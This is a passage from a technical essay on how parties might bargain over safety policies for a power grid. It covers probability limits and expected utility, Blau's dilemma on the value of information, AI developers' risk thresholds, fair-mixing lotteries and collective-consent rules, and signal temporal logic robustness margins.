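
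### Why a limit is not an expected utility

If a party cares only whether harm happens, its expected utility must be linear in the harm probability. A limit of δ gives the same score to every probability between 0 and δ. A linear function that has the same value at two points is constant, so under any choice of units it would give policies above the limit the same score as those below it.

A limit on harm probability conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose a union accepts only policies with an injury risk of at most 0.05, and prefers the better-paid one when two policies pass. Policy X has a risk of 0.04 and high pay, and policy Y has a risk of 0.01 and lower pay, so the union prefers X. Now mix each with a policy Z that has a risk of 0.20, giving Z a 10% weight. The mixture with X has a risk of 0.056 and fails, while the mixture with Y has a risk of 0.029 and passes. The union now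 prefers the mixture with Y, although both mixtures contain the same share of Z.

A tail average is also inconsistent with expected utility when some policies have harm probabilities above e and others below it. If every policy and the fallback have harm probabilities of at most e, the tail average is p/e, which is consistent with expected utility. On the grid, this happens when e is 0.10 or more, and the bargain is then the same as on the plain probability scale.

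Defenders of a limit can reply that it was never meant to describe preferences over gambles. A limit of 0.05 may express what an employer owes its workers, whatever risk they would accept for higher pay. That position is reasonable, but it gives a bargaining rule only a pass or fail for each policy. Using 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail as utilities implies that the union values a reduction in risk from 0.051 to 0.05 as much as one from 0.10 to 0, which is implausible.

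### Blau's dilemma

Probability limits can also make free information look harmful. Suppose a plan has an overall risk of 4 per cent, which passes a 5 per cent limit. A free test has a 10 per cent chance of showing that the risk is really 40 per cent, and otherwise shows that it is zero. In the first case, the operator must drop the plan. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the operator and a harmless substitute is worth 6 (both figures are invented). The operator gets 10 without the test and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 with it, so the test appears to be worth −0.4.

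Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a similar example for chance-constrained programming, the method of choosing the best plan that meets a probability limit. In it, even perfect information had a negative value and was worse than partial information. The plan above shows how this can happen. A detector that predicts half of the harmful cases would stop the plan 2 per cent of the time and lower the operator's score by 0.08. A perfect detector would stop it 4 per cent of the time and lower the score by 0.16. The better detector lowers the score more because the score leaves out the harm it prevents.

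Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, disputed that there was a dilemma. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they complained that Blau hinted at his wider objections without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson then compared the method, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), with one that counts the cost of corrective action taken after the uncertainty is resolved. They called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied them with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that their critics' example was in error. The critics replied in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning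 Their Response* (1984) that this was a side issue and did not affect their conclusions.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that information cannot have negative value under expected utility, because a person who may ignore it is never worse off for having it. It also shows that free information can be bad for a cautious decision maker who must act on the signal. A limit that applies again after the test can make information harmful in the same way, since the operator is no longer allowed to continue with the plan once its known risk is 40 per cent.

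One remedy is to apply the limit only once, to the overall risk before the test. The operator may then ignore the result, so the test cannot make things worse. But the operator may also send crews out knowing that their risk is 40 per cent, on the grounds that it would have been zero with a different result, and the crews would have good reason to object.

Another remedy is to assign a penalty to harm. If the penalty for a breach is 20 units, the plan is worth 10 − 0.04 × 20, or 9.2, without the test. With the test, the operator switches to the substitute after a bad result and gets 9.6, so the test is worth 0.4. If the penalty is only 5, the operator continues whatever the result and the test is worth nothing. The test's value is never negative under this approach. Jagannathan proposed a utility function of this sort in 1985. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in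 Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that the new problem is not equivalent to the original, so the absence of negative values in it does not refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within the chance-constrained method. LaValle's objection is sound, but a party that adopts the new problem escapes the dilemma. It then has to set a penalty for injuries, which it may have chosen a limit to avoid. An engineer can derive a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, from the limit itself, though the parties would still have to accept it.

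A party may also keep the limit and accept the loss of 0.4 to protect workers. This seems the most natural reading of a safety rule, but it gives the operator a reason not to test. The regulator would then have to decide which tests are compulsory.

The ARIA programme's form of limit avoids part of the problem. In an updated version of his thesis, Dalrymple asks that the share of unsafe runs stay below a ceiling for every one of an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. If the 40 per cent risk belonged to one of those conditions, the verifier would reject the plan at the outset. A later test that revealed which condition holds could not push a certified plan over the limit, but a test could if it revealed something the initial conditions leave open, such as next month's weather. Keeping the share of unsafe runs below the ceiling even in the worst condition may also rule out every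 policy.

Tail averages misstate the value of information in the opposite direction. The plan with a 4 per cent risk has a 5 per cent tail average of 0.8. After the test, the tail average is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1. The score improves from 0.8 to 0.1 even if the operator continues whatever the result and the same number of people get hurt.

### Thresholds for AI risk

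Developers of the most capable AI models publish thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and these also take different forms. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the cyber thresholds of three companies. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describe capabilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. They report that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

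For the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and biological weapons, they propose expected harm as the common unit. For each route of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. They add up the increase over what would happen without AI across all routes, then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. The same model may be acceptable under restricted access but not with published weights, which anyone can copy and modify.

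The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each phase of the attack, so small gains compound. If an attack has five phases and AI raises the chance of completing each from 0.5 to 0.55 (invented figures), the overall chance rises from 0.031 to 0.050, an increase of about 60 per cent. Estimates of expected harm therefore depend heavily on measuring each phase accurately.

Anterola and colleagues stress that their parameter values are illustrative. They assume that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that damage by 1 per cent, the added harm would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too weak to support any figure. For automated AI research, they base the threshold on whether a model breaks the trend in the rate of AI progress,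 rather than on expected harm.

Laws in California and New York instead define catastrophic risk by the size of the event, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The paper warns that California's figure applies to a single incident, so it does not match an annual total. Suppose one route of attack has 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage, and another has one attempt a year with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. Both have an expected harm of $10 million a year, but only the second could cause an event large enough to meet the laws' definition.

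The difference between U and V is this gap between expected harm and the size of the worst events. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A threshold needs both to separate the two routes. Anterola and colleagues intend their thresholds as a common minimum that companies may exceed. In a bargain over AI policies, such a minimum could filter the list of policies, and a graded measure of harm could supply the utilities for those that pass. Filtering can still change the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice, as leaving out policy R did in the opening section.

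## Choosing when each party only accepts or rejects a policy

Sometimes the parties will say only whether they accept or reject each policy. Choo and colleagues point out that many requirements for high-stakes AI act as gates, so failing one critical check blocks a deployment. Approval processes also rarely ask anyone for a complete utility function. In these cases, a bargaining rule has to work with utilities of 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

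A requirement such as "no long blackout this year" applies to individual runs, so it gives policies graded scores (0.99 for A and 0.97 for B). A limit on the blackout risk applies to the policy itself. With a limit of 0.01, C gets the same score as A, although C's blackout risk is a hundredth of A's. Economists call a party's preferences dichotomous if the party sorts the options into two groups and is indifferent within each group.

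If both parties reject the fallback, the product of their gains is 1 for a policy that both accept and 0 for any other policy. The Nash rule can therefore identify the policies that both accept, but it ranks them equally. Under the earlier limits of 0.01 for residents and 0.06 for crews, only A is acceptable to both.

If A is removed from the list, residents accept only C and crews accept only B, so both Nash products are 0, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also ties. Allowing lotteries breaks the tie. If each party cares only whether it accepts the policy drawn, its utility is the probability of drawing a policy it accepts. If C is drawn with probability q and B otherwise, the Nash product is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2, a fair coin toss.

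### Fair mixing

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied lotteries of this kind in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (2005). Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin developed the idea further in *Fair mixing* (2017). The probabilities in their model can also be shares of time or money, such as the hours a public broadcaster gives to each language.

Suppose three parties accept only policy D and two accept only policy E. The rules give three different answers:

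- The utilitarian rule always takes D, because D satisfies three parties and E only two.
- The egalitarian rule draws D and E with equal chances, so every party has a chance of 0.5.
- The Nash rule draws D with the probability x that maximises x³(1 − x)². At the maximum, 3/x equals 2/(1 − x), so x is 0.6.

In general, if the parties fall into camps that have no acceptable policy in common, the Nash rule gives each camp a share of the probability proportional to its size, as in the 60/40 split. Disagreements within one camp do not affect the chances of the others. Because a camp's share depends on how many parties it contains, residents had more influence when three district councils represented them. This seems fair if each party is one person, but organisations that can split themselves up could gain influence by doing so.

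Aziz and colleagues also examine the conditional utilitarian rule, which Conal Duddy introduced in 2015. Each of the n parties assigns 1/n of the probability to whichever of its acceptable policies has the most supporters, splitting that share equally if there is a tie. With D and E, the rule also gives 60/40.

The two rules can differ when parties accept some of the same policies. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five donors who approve different charitable projects. The table restates the example with policies F, G, H and J, and shows each party's chance of getting a policy it accepts. The egalitarian column is not in the paper.

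| Party | Accepts | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Conditional utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F, H | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | F, J | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | G, H | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | G, J | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | F | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lottery | | F | 50% F, 50% G | 60% F, 40% G | 60% F, 20% G, 10% H, 10% J |

The conditional utilitarian lottery wastes some probability. If the 10 per cent chances of H and J went to F and G instead, party 5's chance of getting a policy it accepts would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and nobody else's would change.

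### What the rules guarantee

Aziz and colleagues compare the rules by the following properties:

- Efficiency: no other lottery would help one party without hurting another.
- Strategyproofness: no party can raise its chance of getting an acceptable policy by lying about which policies it accepts.
- Individual fair share: each of n parties has a chance of at least 1/n.
- Unanimous fair share: if a group of parties accepts exactly the same policies, each member's chance is at least the group's share of all parties.
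- Average fair share: if the members of a group have at least one acceptable policy in common, their average chance is at least the group's share of all parties.
- Strict participation: a party gains by taking part, unless it would have been certain of an acceptable policy anyway.

| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Conditional utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
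| Strategyproofness | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Individual fair share | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimous fair share | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average fair share | No | No | Yes | No |
| Strict participation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the five-party example, parties 3 and 4 both accept G and make up two fifths of the parties, so average fair share requires that they have an average chance of at least 0.4 of getting a policy they accept. The Nash rule gives them 0.4, while the conditional utilitarian rule gives them 0.3.

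The egalitarian rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose one party accepts F and G, another accepts only G, and a third accepts only H. The rule picks G or H with probability 1/2 each. If the first party claims to accept only F, the rule picks each of the three policies with probability 1/3. The first party actually accepts both F and G, so its chance of getting a policy it accepts rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

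A party seems to gain less by manipulating the Nash rule. Aziz and colleagues found an example with 36 parties in which a party that accepts only one policy raises that policy's chance of being chosen from 0.4164 to 0.4180 by claiming to accept a second. A party would need to know nearly everyone else's verdicts to find such an opportunity, but the example doesn't rule out larger gains in other cases.

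None of the four rules is efficient, strategyproof and fair to individuals. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2005 that no efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees individual fair shares. They conjectured that no such rule satisfies even positive share, a much weaker condition requiring only that every party has a nonzero chance of getting a policy it accepts. Brandt and colleagues proved this for at least four policies and six parties. Their proof goes through more than 300 combinations of verdicts, changing one party's verdicts at a time. It assumes only a weak form of strategyproofness, which rules out lies that make the liar certain of getting a policy it accepts.

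These results don't depend on what the options are, because *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* puts no restriction on which parties may accept which options. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) uses this to apply the results to lotteries over the optimal solutions of an optimisation problem. The results also apply to a list of verified policies.

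A short list of options can avoid the conflict. Duddy proved that with at most three options or at most four parties, every lottery over undominated options is efficient. An option is dominated if another one satisfies all the same parties and at least one more. The conditional utilitarian rule uses only undominated options, so it is efficient, strategyproof and fair on the three-policy grid. For longer lists, Aziz and colleagues simulated random verdicts with 3 to 20 parties and options. On average, the conditional utilitarian rule achieved 91 to 99.5 per cent of the largest possible sum of utilities, compared with 88 to 98 per cent for the Nash rule. But real verdicts are not random, and the sum of utilities is only an indirect measure of efficiency.

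Strategyproofness also assumes the parties' preferences really are dichotomous. Suppose both parties can tolerate a risk of 0.03. Residents then accept all three policies and crews accept only B, so the conditional utilitarian rule selects B. If residents claim a limit of 0.01 instead, they accept only A and C, and the rule draws B with probability 0.5 and A and C with probability 0.25 each. The blackout risk falls from 0.03 to about 0.0175, and the injury risk rises from 0.03 to 0.05. Residents who care about reducing risk below their limit therefore gain by lying. Strategyproofness guarantees only that lying can't raise their chance of getting a policy within their true limit, which was already 1.

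### Two ways to judge a lottery

Under fair mixing, a lottery's value to a party is the chance that it draws a policy the party accepts. A party that limits the probability of harm could instead compare the lottery's overall probability of harm with its limit. The choice of method can determine whether an agreement exists.

Suppose A is still off the list and the operator draws C with probability c and B otherwise. The overall blackout risk is 0.03 − 0.0299c and the injury risk is 0.03 + 0.05c. The residents' limit of 0.01 on blackout risk requires c to be at least 0.67, but the crews' limit of 0.06 on injury risk requires c to be at most 0.6, so no mix of B and C satisfies both parties.

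If the residents' limit is 0.015, c only has to be at least 0.502, so any c between 0.502 and 0.6 satisfies both parties. For example, a lottery with 55 per cent C and 45 per cent B has a blackout risk of 0.0136 and an injury risk of 0.0575. Both are within the limits, although neither policy alone meets both limits. But if each party judges the lottery by the policy drawn, the residents have only a 55 per cent chance of an acceptable policy and the crews only 45 per cent. The Nash rule then selects a fair coin toss, which has an overall blackout risk of 0.01505, slightly above the residents' limit.

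Residents who care only whether a blackout happens have good reason to use the overall probability. If they judged by the policy drawn, they would object whenever the operator drew B, yet they might accept a single policy that gave every run the same probability as the lottery does. That would violate the first premise of the expected-utility argument, that a party judges a policy only by the probabilities of its runs. A union whose limit expresses what an employer owes its workers can reasonably insist on judging the policy drawn. In 55 per cent of cases its members would work for a year under an injury risk of 0.08, and the fact that the operator might have drawn B would not help them.

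Choo and colleagues justify mixing with the example of a service that sends 90 per cent of its traffic to a high-performance but riskier model and 10 per cent to a more robust one. That argument applies to users who send many requests, but not to a grid that draws one policy at random for the whole year.

### Finding a lottery that everyone accepts

Choo and colleagues study how to find a lottery over policies that every party accepts. Each of n parties has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of m policies, and accepts a lottery if its expected utility is at least its threshold. The algorithm isn't given the utilities or thresholds. It can only propose a lottery to a party and receive a yes or no. It must return a lottery that all parties accept or establish that none exists.

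If a party judges by overall harm, its utility is the satisfaction probability and its threshold is one minus its limit, so residents with a limit of 0.015 have a threshold of 0.985. The model also covers parties that judge by the policy drawn. Their utilities are 0 or 1, and their threshold is the smallest chance of an acceptable policy they would accept. If two parties have no acceptable policy in common and each requires at least a 0.6 chance of getting one it accepts, no lottery satisfies both.

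To learn one party's requirements, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Ask the party about each policy on its own. If it accepts all of them, it accepts every lottery. If it rejects all of them, it rejects every lottery and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, take a policy it rejects and a policy it accepts, and search for the smallest share of the accepted policy that makes the mix acceptable. Halving the range with each question finds this turning point quickly.
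3. Repeat until there are m − 1 turning points. These determine exactly which lotteries the party accepts.

With only B and C on the list, each party has one turning point. Residents begin to accept when the share of C reaches about 50.2 per cent, and crews when the share of B reaches 40 per cent. To identify a turning point exactly, the algorithm relies on all utilities and thresholds being multiples of some small number ε. On the grid, ε can be 0.0001, so about 27 questions are enough. To answer the last few, residents would have to distinguish between lotteries whose chances differ by less than one in a million. A committee could not do this reliably, so in practice the parties would have to settle for approximate turning points.

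With many parties, the algorithm proposes a lottery and asks the parties in turn until one rejects it. It then learns that party's requirements, proposes a new lottery that meets all the requirements learned so far, and starts again. This avoids learning everyone's requirements in full. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε).

A randomised version learns the requirements of a small sample of parties, then makes parties that reject its proposals more likely to be in the next sample. With m policies and n parties, it learns the requirements of at most about m³ log n parties on average, up to a constant factor. For three policies and a million residents, m³ log n is about 370. But it still has to check its proposals with every party. Choo and colleagues prove that when parties far outnumber policies, the worst-case number of questions must grow at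 least in proportion to the number of parties, because any party left out might have rejected the lottery.

Knowing which parties are likely to object also helps. If the algorithm starts with them and needs to learn only one party's requirements in full, the number of questions falls to the order of n + m log(1/ε). Asking the parties in a bad order doesn't make the result wrong or raise the worst-case bound.

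If no acceptable lottery exists, the algorithm can identify a group of at most m parties whose requirements cannot all be met, without asking further questions. A regulator would then know whose limits to discuss, or that the engineers need to design another policy. Finding the lottery that the most parties accept is harder. Choo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard even when all utilities and thresholds are known, so there is probably no efficient method for large cases. With three policies, however, the lotteries form a triangle, which the parties' requirements divide into regions, and a computer can check every region.

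The algorithm looks for any acceptable lottery, fair or not. It puts as much probability as possible on the first policy on its list, then on the second, and so on. With B first, it returns about 49.8 per cent B, which leaves residents exactly at their limit and crews with an injury risk of about 0.055. With C first, it returns 60 per cent C, which leaves crews exactly at their limit and lowers the blackout risk to about 0.012. The order of the list decides which party gets more safety than its limit requires. The parties could instead use the limits to define the range of acceptable lotteries and then apply the Nash rule to their plain probability gains. That selects the acceptable lottery with the least C, because the crews lose proportionally more from each increase in C's probability than the residents gain.

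### Collective consent

Parties may be willing to give both a graded utility and a verdict. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, each party assigns a utility to every option and approves those above a threshold it sets. A rule then returns the set of options the group as a whole consents to, which may include all of them or none. The group chooses from this set afterwards. One of the paper's examples is deciding which dispatch actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval.

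The paper gives three reasons for withholding consent from an option:

- Too few parties approve of it.
- It imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority.
- A decisively better option is available, for example one that everybody approves when someone disapproves of this one.

A simple rule for the first reason is to require approval from a fixed share of the parties, such as half. For the second, the paper proposes the disapproval veto core, adapted from earlier work by Moulin. A group of parties can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options that they all prefer to it is larger than one minus the group's share of the parties. For example, a group with 40 per cent of the parties can block an option they all disapprove of if there are more than 60 per cent of the options that they all prefer to it. Under this rule, s of n parties can block up to a fraction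 s/n of the options, whatever the others report.

A majority can fail to block an option if its members disagree about which alternatives are better. The paper therefore also proposes the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the number of opponents with the number of supporters rather than the total number of parties. An option with more opponents than supporters can never get consent, and a group of s parties out of n can block up to a fraction s/(n − s) of the options. Ten parties out of a hundred can block about 11 per cent of the options, and forty can block about 67 per cent.

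The table applies these rules to the grid with limits of 0.01 and 0.06, and to the five parties that disagree about D and E. The variants of C are the two near-copies from the discussion of ranking-based rules.

| Options | Approval by at least half | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A | A |
| B, C | B, C | B, C | None |
| B, C and two variants of C | All four | The two variants | None |
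| D (three supporters), E (two) | D | D | None |

When all three policies are available, residents can block B because they prefer two thirds of the options to it, and crews can block C for the same reason. Without A, each party prefers only half of the options to the one it rejects, which is not enough to block it. If variants of C are added, residents can block B again because they prefer every version of C to it, but nobody can block the two variants, even though crews reject both. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the disapproval veto core. The approval-weighted version is unaffected in this example, but it leaves the parties with no policy to choose.

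To address the third reason, the paper compares options in pairs. Each party backs an option it approves over one it disapproves, and if it disapproves of both, it backs the one it prefers. An option is removed if another option beats it and no chain of wins or ties leads from it back to that option. Applying this test after the approval-weighted veto core addresses all three reasons.

The researchers tested the rules on five datasets: people's judgements of AI answers to ethical questions (319 cases), simulated elections (600), surveys from real elections (9), priorities for kidney allocation (60), and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars (60). The disapproval veto core allowed at least one option that fewer than half the parties approved in 52 of the AI cases, all nine real elections, and every kidney and self-driving case. In 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases, requiring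 majority approval allowed an option that a minority should have been able to block under the disapproval veto core.

The approval-weighted version had neither problem, as the paper had already proved, so the experiments are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail in practice. Everyone approved of at least one answer in 175 of the AI cases, and in most of these the approval-weighted version also allowed answers that somebody had rejected. None of the data concerned physical safety, and the approvals in the self-driving cases were generated from people's choices between dilemmas rather than collected directly.

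The paper assumes that parties report their views truthfully and leaves incentives to future work. In the grid example, a party could gain by claiming a stricter limit than it really has. Suppose residents can tolerate a blackout risk of 0.03 and crews an injury risk of 0.08, so both approve of all three policies and all three get consent. If the crews claim a limit of 0.05, they are counted as disapproving of A and C. The disapproval veto core then removes C, and the approval-weighted version removes both A and C, leaving only B, the crews' favourite.

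## Scoring by safety margin

An accept/reject verdict on a policy doesn't show by how much the policy meets the requirement. When a requirement limits a measured quantity, such as the temperature of a power line, a computer can also score each run by its margin, which is how far the quantity stays from the limit. A party could use the average margin over runs as its utility, which would reflect differences of degree between policies. However, the average can be higher for a policy that breaks the requirement more often, and two wordings of the same requirement can lead to different bargains.

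### Computing a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a logic for quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements are inequalities f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the measured state. It combines them with "not", "and", "or" and time-window operators such as "always during the next hour".

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the usual definition of the margin, which researchers call robustness. It builds up from the inequalities:

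- The margin of f(x) ≥ 0 at a given moment is the value of f(x).
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller margin and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window and "eventually" the largest.

For "line temperature always below 90 degrees", f(x) is 90 − x. Suppose a sensor takes five readings:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 71 | 78 | 86 | 83 | 74 |
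| Margin | 19 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 16 |

The run's margin is 4, the smallest value in the bottom row. Suppose the operator also wants the line to cool below 75 degrees at some point during the last three readings. The margins for those readings are −11, −8 and 1, and the margin for an "eventually" requirement is the largest of them, 1. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of 4 and 1, which is 1.

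Some requirements concern timing, so Donzé and Maler define a second margin, in units of time, which is how far events could shift without changing whether the requirement is met. If power must be restored within eight hours and returns after seven and a half, the margin is half an hour.

### What the margin guarantees

A run with a positive margin satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative margin violates it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved this for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. A run with a margin of zero is exactly on the boundary, so it may either satisfy or violate the formula.

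They also proved that the verdict stays the same if every reading changes by less than the size of the margin. This holds because changing every input of a minimum or maximum by less than some amount changes the output by less than that amount. In the example, the line stayed below 90 degrees even if every reading was wrong by 3 degrees.

The same argument applies to the gaps between readings. If the line cannot warm by 4 degrees or more between consecutive readings, it stayed below 90 in between. A run that peaked at 89 would also pass, but its margin of 1 would give the operator much weaker evidence.

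### How an average margin can favour the riskier policy

A policy produces many possible runs, so a party needs one number to summarise their margins. The average can favour a policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy has a margin of +10 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise, and another has a margin of +2 with probability 0.999 and −1 otherwise. The averages are 9.45 and about 2.0, so the first policy scores much higher, although it fails fifty times as often.

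The first policy scores higher because its extra clearance in ordinary runs outweighs its failures. For the second policy to score higher, a failure would have to count as about −153 instead of −1. Counting every margin above 2 as 2 would also put the second policy ahead, with an average of about 2.0 against 1.85 for the first.

A party could also use the tail average, which is the average margin over the worst 5 per cent of runs. It is −1 for the first policy and about 1.94 for the second. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) takes this approach, applying risk measures to the margins of a random process.

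With a single limit, scoring by average margin also means that the limit has no effect on the bargain. The average margin for "always below 90 degrees" is 90 minus the average peak temperature. Lowering the limit to 80 would reduce the utility of every policy and of the fallback by 10, so each policy's gain over the fallback would stay the same.

Suppose the grid's residents call a blackout long if it exceeds eight hours, and measure their safety margin as eight hours minus the year's longest outage. Suppose also that every long blackout lasts 20 hours. These outage lengths are invented. The crews use plain probability.

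| Policy | Longest outage in a compliant year (hours) | Average longest outage (hours) | Residents' gain | Crews' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.17 | 4.23 | 0.04 | 0.169 |
| B | 5 | 5.45 | 1.95 | 0.07 | 0.137 |
| C | 7 | 7.00 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Present system | 6 | 7.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules now both select A instead of B. Residents rank C last of the three policies because it lets ordinary outages run close to the limit, even though it almost never causes a long blackout. Setting the limit at 10 or 15 hours would give exactly the same gains.

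### Two ways of writing one requirement

Suppose a safety rule requires a nonnegative quantity x to be less than 10. An engineer can write this as 10 − x > 0 or as 100 − x² > 0. Both forms occur in practice. For example, x might be the current in a line, where the heat produced grows with x². Policy P has x = 2 and gives the other party a margin of 3, while policy Q has x = 6 and gives the other party a margin of 5. The fallback has a margin of 0 for both parties, so each party's gain equals its margin.

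| Form | First party's margin under P | First party's margin under Q | Product for P | Product for Q | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − x | 8 | 4 | 24 | 20 | P |
| 100 − x² | 96 | 64 | 288 | 320 | Q |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice also moves from P to Q. Both forms of the requirement pass and fail the same runs, but if u is the margin in the first form, the margin in the second is 20u − u². This nonlinear change makes the first party's gains level off, so that party does worse in the bargain. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) notes that there are infinitely many ways to turn an STL formula into a number with the right sign.

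The difference arises because Donzé and Maler use the value of f itself as the margin, so it limits disturbances in the units of f. A margin of 64 means that the requirement still holds if x² changes by less than 64. Fainekos and Pappas instead use the distance from the current state to the edge of the permitted set. Both forms of the requirement permit the same values of x, so both get a margin of 10 − x under this method. The parties still have to agree whether to measure distance in current or in heat.

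The wording of a requirement can still affect its margin, because the recursive calculation can understate the distance. If x stays at 0 throughout a run, the requirement "x is always between −2 and 2" gives a margin of 2. Fainekos and Pappas rewrite it as "x is always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1", which permits the same runs, and the margin falls to 1. In another of their examples, the formula requires that x be at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. No run can violate this, yet the margin for this run is 0.

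If a run satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", the recursive margin provably equals the true distance. A party bargaining with margins should therefore avoid "or" where a single range would do. Keeping the margin exact is harder for requirements with a deadline, because they need "eventually", which takes a maximum as "or" does.

### Combining quantities with different units

Although changing the units of a party's whole utility does not affect the Nash choice, changing the units of one quantity inside a formula can, because the minimum and maximum compare quantities directly. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem. Its example is a car that must exceed a speed of 20 whenever the engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute, so the formula compares margins in the thousands with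 margins in the tens.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot that must be past position 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with its battery above 30 per cent. At position 6, the joint margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or 100 per cent. They divide each margin by the range of its quantity, so the position margin becomes 0.1. The battery margin becomes 0.5 when the battery is at 80 per cent, but only 0.01 at 31 per cent, where it determines the score.

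Someone has to choose the ranges, however, and that choice can reverse a party's own ranking. Suppose a party wants the line to stay below 90 degrees and no outage to last over eight hours. In one run the line peaks at 86 degrees and the longest outage is three hours. In another the line peaks at 78 degrees and the longest outage is six hours. Dividing the temperature margins by 100 degrees and the outage margins by 24 hours, then taking the smaller result for each run, gives scores of 0.04 and 0.083, so the second run ranks higher. If the temperature range is instead 20 degrees, perhaps because the line normally runs between 70 and 90, the scores are 0.2 and 0.083, so the first run ranks higher.

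The ranges also affect ARIA's idea of merging the parties' requirements into one function that scores each run. If that function takes the smaller of the residents' and the crews' margins, the ranges determine how many hours of outage count as much as a given danger to the crews.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses a curve instead of a fixed range. It replaces f(x) with its hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1 and reduces the influence of outliers on a learning algorithm. This is a poor choice for bargaining because changing units can again alter which policy the Nash rule selects. The first party's margins of 8 and 4 under P and Q become about 1.000 and 0.999, so that party is nearly indifferent between the policies and the rule selects Q. If the party measures x in units ten times as large, the margins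 are 0.8 and 0.4, which become about 0.66 and 0.38, and the rule selects P.

### Smoothed and averaged scores

The minimum is awkward for training a controller because cooling the line at any moment except the hottest leaves the margin unchanged, so a learning algorithm gets no credit for partial progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*.

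One common remedy replaces the maximum of several margins a₁, …, aₘ with the smooth approximation

(1/β) ln Σ exp(βaᵢ),

and the minimum with a similar formula. A larger β gives a closer fit. However, the sign is no longer reliable. Suppose the line must cool below 75 degrees at some point during ten readings and every reading is 75.1. Each margin is −0.1, so the requirement fails, but with β = 10 the approximate score is −0.1 + ln(10)/10, or about +0.13. Engineers can require the score to exceed the largest possible error, at the cost of rejecting some runs that pass.

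Mehdipour and colleagues use averages that keep the sign correct. For "and" and "always", if every normalised margin is positive, the score is the geometric mean of one plus each margin, minus one. If any margin is zero or negative, the score is the average of the margins after setting the positive ones to zero. "Or" and "eventually" use the same rules with the signs reversed. A run that stays far from the limit most of the time therefore scores better than one that only just complies throughout.

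Using the averaged score instead of the minimum changes how a party ranks runs. The five readings have margins of 0.19, 0.12, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.16 after dividing by a range of 100 degrees, and the averaged score is about 0.115. A line that stays at 80 degrees throughout scores 0.10 by either method. The run that reached 86 degrees therefore ranks higher by the averaged score, while the steady run ranks higher by the minimum, 0.10 to 0.04.

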